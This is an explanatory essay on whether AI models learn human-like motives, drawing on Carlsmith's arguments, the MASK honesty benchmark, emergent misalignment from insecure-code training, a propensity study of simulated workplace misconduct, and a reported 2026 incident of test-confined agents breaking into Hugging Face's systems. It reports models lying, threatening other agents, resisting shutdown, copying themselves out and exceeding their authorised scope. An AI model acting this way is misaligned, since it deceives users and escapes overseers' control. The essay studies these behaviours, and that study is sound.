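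Barnett makes a good case that specification turned out easier than the stories about genies and brooms suggested. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. But one commenter asked how anyone could know that it only predicts them, and another, Vojta Kovarik, thought that current models do care about our preferences. In his view, the dispute was always over whether powerful AI would care robustly, meaning that it would have no competing aims, apply its values properly in new cases and keep to them under much greater pressure to get results. Researchers can test at least the last two in existing models.

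### Learning the concepts before the motives

In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a reason to expect some connection between knowing what people value and caring about it. During pretraining, a model learns what people mean by "helpful", "harmless" and "honest". Post-training then rewards it for being all three. Because the model already has these concepts, he thinks they are more likely to structure its motives. Natural selection couldn't work this way, because until recently no animal had a concept of inclusive fitness that could have been turned into a goal. Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, and said he was speaking only for himself.

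His argument suggests that human-like motives are more likely, but not which ones to expect. A pretrained model also has the concepts of flattery, showing off and getting away with something. If raters reward an answer because it sounds true, the reward could strengthen either honesty or the wish to be believed, both of which are human motives.

Carlsmith also looked at how models had misbehaved up to then. In tests, some had deceived people, hidden their abilities, resisted being shut down or tried to copy themselves elsewhere, but mostly for reasons people can recognise. Some were trying to be helpful, prevent harm or finish a task, and some had slipped into a different human-like character. Others may have come to want power or survival for its own sake. He had yet to see an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a truly strange goal, though he added, "this could change fast".

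He thinks many people who worry about AI weigh the evidence one-sidedly, taking a chatbot's threats as a sign that alignment is hard but not taking the absence of more threats as a sign that it is easy. Like Scott Alexander, he does not treat strange inner machinery as proof of an alien mind. He compares the whole system's behaviour with a person's, and finds that training has produced good conduct that carries over fairly well to situations somewhat different from those in training.

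Even so, Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that current models' motives would turn out to be very strange if we understood them. He says some transcripts of models' reasoning, published by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, gave him a creepy sense of an alien mind. His optimism rests mainly on the claim that an AI with strange motives can still be safe if it reliably refuses to go rogue.

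### Believing one thing and stating another

Honesty is a good test case, because a model that knows the truth can be asked to hide it. Many tests that developers call honesty tests only measure whether a model's answers are correct. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from correctness by comparing the truth, what the model believes and what it states.

| Model believes | Model tells the guest | Accurate belief? | Honest statement? |
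|---|---|---|---|
| Nuts | Nuts | Yes | Yes |
| Nuts | No nuts | Yes | No |
| No nuts | No nuts | No | Yes |
| No nuts | Nuts | No | No |

The third model endangers the guest without lying, while the fourth model lies and happens to tell the truth.

The benchmark has 1,500 examples, which people wrote and checked. Each includes a prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false, such as a request for a press statement that would mislead the public. To find out what the model believes, Ren and colleagues ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. On a sample of 150, this procedure agreed with human labels 86.4 per cent of the time.

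Of the ten leading models whose rates the paper lists, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6 per cent of cases, and Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0 per cent. Models often evaded the question, so none was plainly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. When Ren and colleagues later asked the models about their answers, the models reported that they had lied.

Across 27 models, the amount of computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Larger models therefore knew more but did not lie less. The negative correlation may make them look more dishonest than they are, because the honesty score is one minus the share of all examples in which the model lies, and a model cannot lie about a fact if it has no belief about it. Suppose a small model has beliefs about 40 per cent of the facts and a large one about 90 per cent. If each lies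 in half the cases where it has a belief, the small model scores 80 per cent and the large one 55, although they are equally willing to lie. An online summary of the study, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, makes only the safer claim that honesty does not correlate with general capability.

The models may also lie because they put helpfulness above honesty, rather than because they are indifferent to human values. This motive is familiar from people, such as a press officer who writes a false statement because the boss wants one. Developers can change this balance. Ren and colleagues made models more honest with simple methods, including one that directly adjusts a network's internal activity, though many lies remained.

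It is still unclear whether the pattern holds for the models of 2026. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, which announces a project to find out, notes that developers have reported MASK results for only a few newer models. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* ranked Claude Opus 4.5 as the safest frontier model at the time, but the ranking averaged several tests, combining honesty with other qualities such as resistance to misuse.

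A newer study, CaML's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026), suggests that developers' choices are an important influence. It makes one model the manager of another that refuses to do a task, then records whether the manager threatens its subordinate and whether it lies about the result. The results split clearly by developer. Anthropic's models neither made threats nor reported successes that had not happened, and other companies' models did not share this record. If greater capability by itself made models honest or dishonest, we would expect the results to split by capability instead.

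### One bad habit and many others

If models learn motives in the combinations found in humans, training one trait should change others that go with it in people or in stories about people. Jan Betley and colleagues came across an effect like this, which they called emergent misalignment, and published it in 2025. A version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming tasks. In each one, a user asked for ordinary help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The training data contained no opinions about people, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions selected for the purpose, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from the original GPT-4o. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should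 enslave humanity, dangerous advice to bored users, and a choice of leading Nazis as dinner party guests. In the *Nature* version, the rate reached 50 per cent for some models.

Two comparisons help explain the result. In one, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but for a user who had asked for it to teach a security class. This training did not produce the broad change, so the insecure code alone cannot have caused it. The change seems to depend on the kind of assistant that would slip such code to someone who trusts it. In the other, researchers trained a model to comply with harmful requests. That model complied far more often than the one trained on insecure code, but it volunteered hostile views less often. The insecure-code model had therefore not simply lost its safety training.

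We can describe what happened as a choice between explanations of the 6,000 examples. For each character c that the assistant might have,

P(c | examples) is proportional to P(c) × P(examples | c).

An assistant that is malicious in general and one that is malicious about code but kind about everything else would both write the insecure code, so the examples fit them equally well. But human writing contains many more characters of the first kind. If pretraining made the first character 100 times as likely as the second, it is still 100 times as likely after training on the examples. Training does not literally carry out this calculation, and the 20 per cent rate shows that the model did not fully adopt the new character. Still, the calculation explains why such narrow training could have such broad effects.

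This supports Carlsmith's view that human concepts shape what a model learns to do. If a model learned each habit separately, with no connection to human ideas, there would be no reason for training on bad code to also make it choose Nazis as dinner guests. But this combination comes more from human writing than from human nature. A programmer who takes a bribe to leave a hole in a bank's software does not usually start to admire Nazis, whereas villains in simple thrillers tend to have many vices at once, and the model behaved more like them.

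Developers could benefit from such bundles, since training a model to be considerate in one area might make it more considerate elsewhere. They also have to worry about small faults in training, because occasionally rewarding cheating could teach a model that it is the sort of assistant that cheats.

### What leads models to break the rules

Betley and colleagues studied how a model's conduct changed when they altered its training. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute varied the situation instead of the training. They tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, where each model had a chance to do something that people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. In another, a model working as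 a security analyst could fail to report that an AI had tried to copy itself to an outside computer.

The researchers varied 12 features of these situations independently. Six were "strategic", meaning they should matter to an agent that misbehaves as a means to its ends. These included whether the AI had a goal that conflicted with people's goals, whether anyone was threatening to replace it, and whether the forbidden action would work. The other six, such as the date and the amount of irrelevant material, were not strategic.

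With more than 600,000 samples, Järviniemi and colleagues estimated how much each feature changed the odds of misconduct. A rise from 1 to 2 per cent roughly doubles the odds, and so does a rise from 33 to 50 per cent. To compare the two groups of features, they measured how much better a statistical model predicted misconduct when it included the strategic features (A), the other features (B), or all 12 (C), and calculated

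strategic share = (A − B + C) ÷ 2C.

For example, improvements of 60, 50 and 100 would give a share of 110 ÷ 200, or 55 per cent. The actual share was slightly over half, and between 30 and 70 per cent for most models. It did not clearly rise or fall as models became more capable.

Instructions had some of the largest effects. Models misbehaved more when the prompt gave them a goal, and less when it told them to avoid actions people would not approve of. A conflict between the AI's goals and people's also had a large effect, and this effect tended to be larger in more capable models. But it made little difference whether the forbidden action would achieve anything. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models were responding more to the salient parts of the story than to the consequences of their actions.

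An agent pursuing a strange goal should have cared a great deal about whether its plan would work. These models behaved more like actors playing a mutinous robot, who would carry out the plan whether or not it could work. That fits the evidence from emergent misalignment, where a model seemed to learn a character. But the models may have missed the sign that a plan would fail, because it was often subtle and the prompts spent several paragraphs describing conflicts and threats.

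The study has other limits. Misconduct was so rare at first that the researchers had to redesign the situations to produce more of it. Some models, especially the Claude 4.5 family, wrote that they were probably being tested. Some of the behavior counted as misconduct was mild. In one case, a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. When the prompt described a conflict of goals, recent Claude models often asked the user to clarify instead of sending the email, as a careful human assistant might.

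### Agents outside their limits in 2026

Simulations like these don't show whether models would act similarly outside them. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI that were supposed to be confined to a test of their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the records and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored, more than stealing the answers.

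In September, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model with a similar problem. In internal tests, the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

On METR's account, the July incident is like the cases Carlsmith had already described, in which a model breaks rules in the course of a task. The agents' apparent goal was to learn how their work would be graded, which anyone who has sat an exam can understand. The incident did not show them pursuing some pattern that means nothing to us. So the best-documented incident of 2026 does not refute Carlsmith's observation that misconduct has mostly served goals people can recognise.

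It does make that observation less reassuring. A student might ask older students about the marking scheme, and a dishonest one might look through the teacher's desk. Hardly any would break into another organisation, and it would be astonishing if more than half of a very large class joined in. The agents' aim was familiar, but they gave it far more weight than a person would, or gave far less weight to the reasons against acting on it. Common sense includes knowing when a goal is not worth what it would take to reach it, and people who know that a test is only a test normally act on that knowledge.

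A goal may seem "recognisable" because of how investigators identify and describe it. They infer motives from an agent's actions and from reasoning it writes in human language, then describe those motives in human terms. A motive for which we have no word might therefore still look like curiosity or ambition. "Understanding the scoring" could also be a means to something else, such as a high score, which training may have led the agent to value for its own sake. A drive to score well in any test, whatever its purpose, would be easy to name but quite unlike anything most people live by.

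### Motives that are almost human

Yudkowsky and Soares are much less reassured than Carlsmith by human-like behaviour. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another online supplement to their book, they deny that an AI which acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is probably 95 per cent nice. They argue that a system might behave well today for many reasons, most of which could lead it to behave differently once it is more intelligent and has far more options. Their example is an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty. If it were powerful enough to get exactly what it wanted, it might repeat the same "best" day for ever. They don't expect this to happen, because anyone skilled enough to instil all the other values could probably have prevented it, but it illustrates how much one missing value could matter.

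They apply the same reasoning to an AI that cares a little about "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nematode worms count as people and build a paradise for them. If it wanted to preserve humanity, its other preferences could lead it to keep an edited version of us, much as people who love nature might edit out the malarial mosquito. They conclude that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target.

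Carlsmith accepts much of this for an AI that pursues its own long-term goals with enormous power, but he denies that developers have to build one. On his account, whether an AI goes rogue depends on how content it is with its permitted options, how strongly it objects to rogue ones, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants the power. A slightly strange value may give it some desire for power, but its objections to going rogue can outweigh that desire, especially if people also limit what it can do.

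Carlsmith wants an AI's objections to be about actions, like the check that a machine has to make before it acts. Someone who refuses to lie may refuse even if this leads to five lies later, because they are not trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. An AI that followed instructions in the same way would let people shut it down, even though it could then follow no more instructions. It would not need perfectly human values to do this. Carlsmith compares it to an image classifier, which sorts pictures somewhat differently from people but is still reliable enough to use.

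Both sides agree that an AI that accepts correction is a better first goal than one people could trust to run the world, but they disagree about whether current methods can make an AI accept correction. Carlsmith himself warns that if one route is forbidden, an AI working hard towards a result has a reason to find the nearest route that nobody thought to forbid. It could then follow every rule and still do what the rules were meant to prevent.

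They also disagree about what we can learn from good behaviour today. Suppose a model is equally likely to have alien or human-like motives, and that an alien model would misbehave in 40 per cent of tests and a human-like one in 10 per cent. Misconduct in one test then raises the probability of alien motives from 50 to 80 per cent (0.2 ÷ 0.25), while good conduct lowers it to 40 per cent (0.3 ÷ 0.75). Carlsmith's complaint about one-sided evidence is correct, because if one result raises a probability, the other must lower it.

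Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that at present an alien model would behave well about as often as a human-like one. This position is consistent, but it implies that neither good conduct nor misconduct in the same tests is evidence of which kind a model is. They could still learn from how a model misbehaves. The details of the July incident count somewhat against strange goals, and also against the idea that models have the firm objections to rogue behaviour that Carlsmith relies on. Hundreds of the agents broke into other people's computers, though they had presumably read countless accounts of why people should not.
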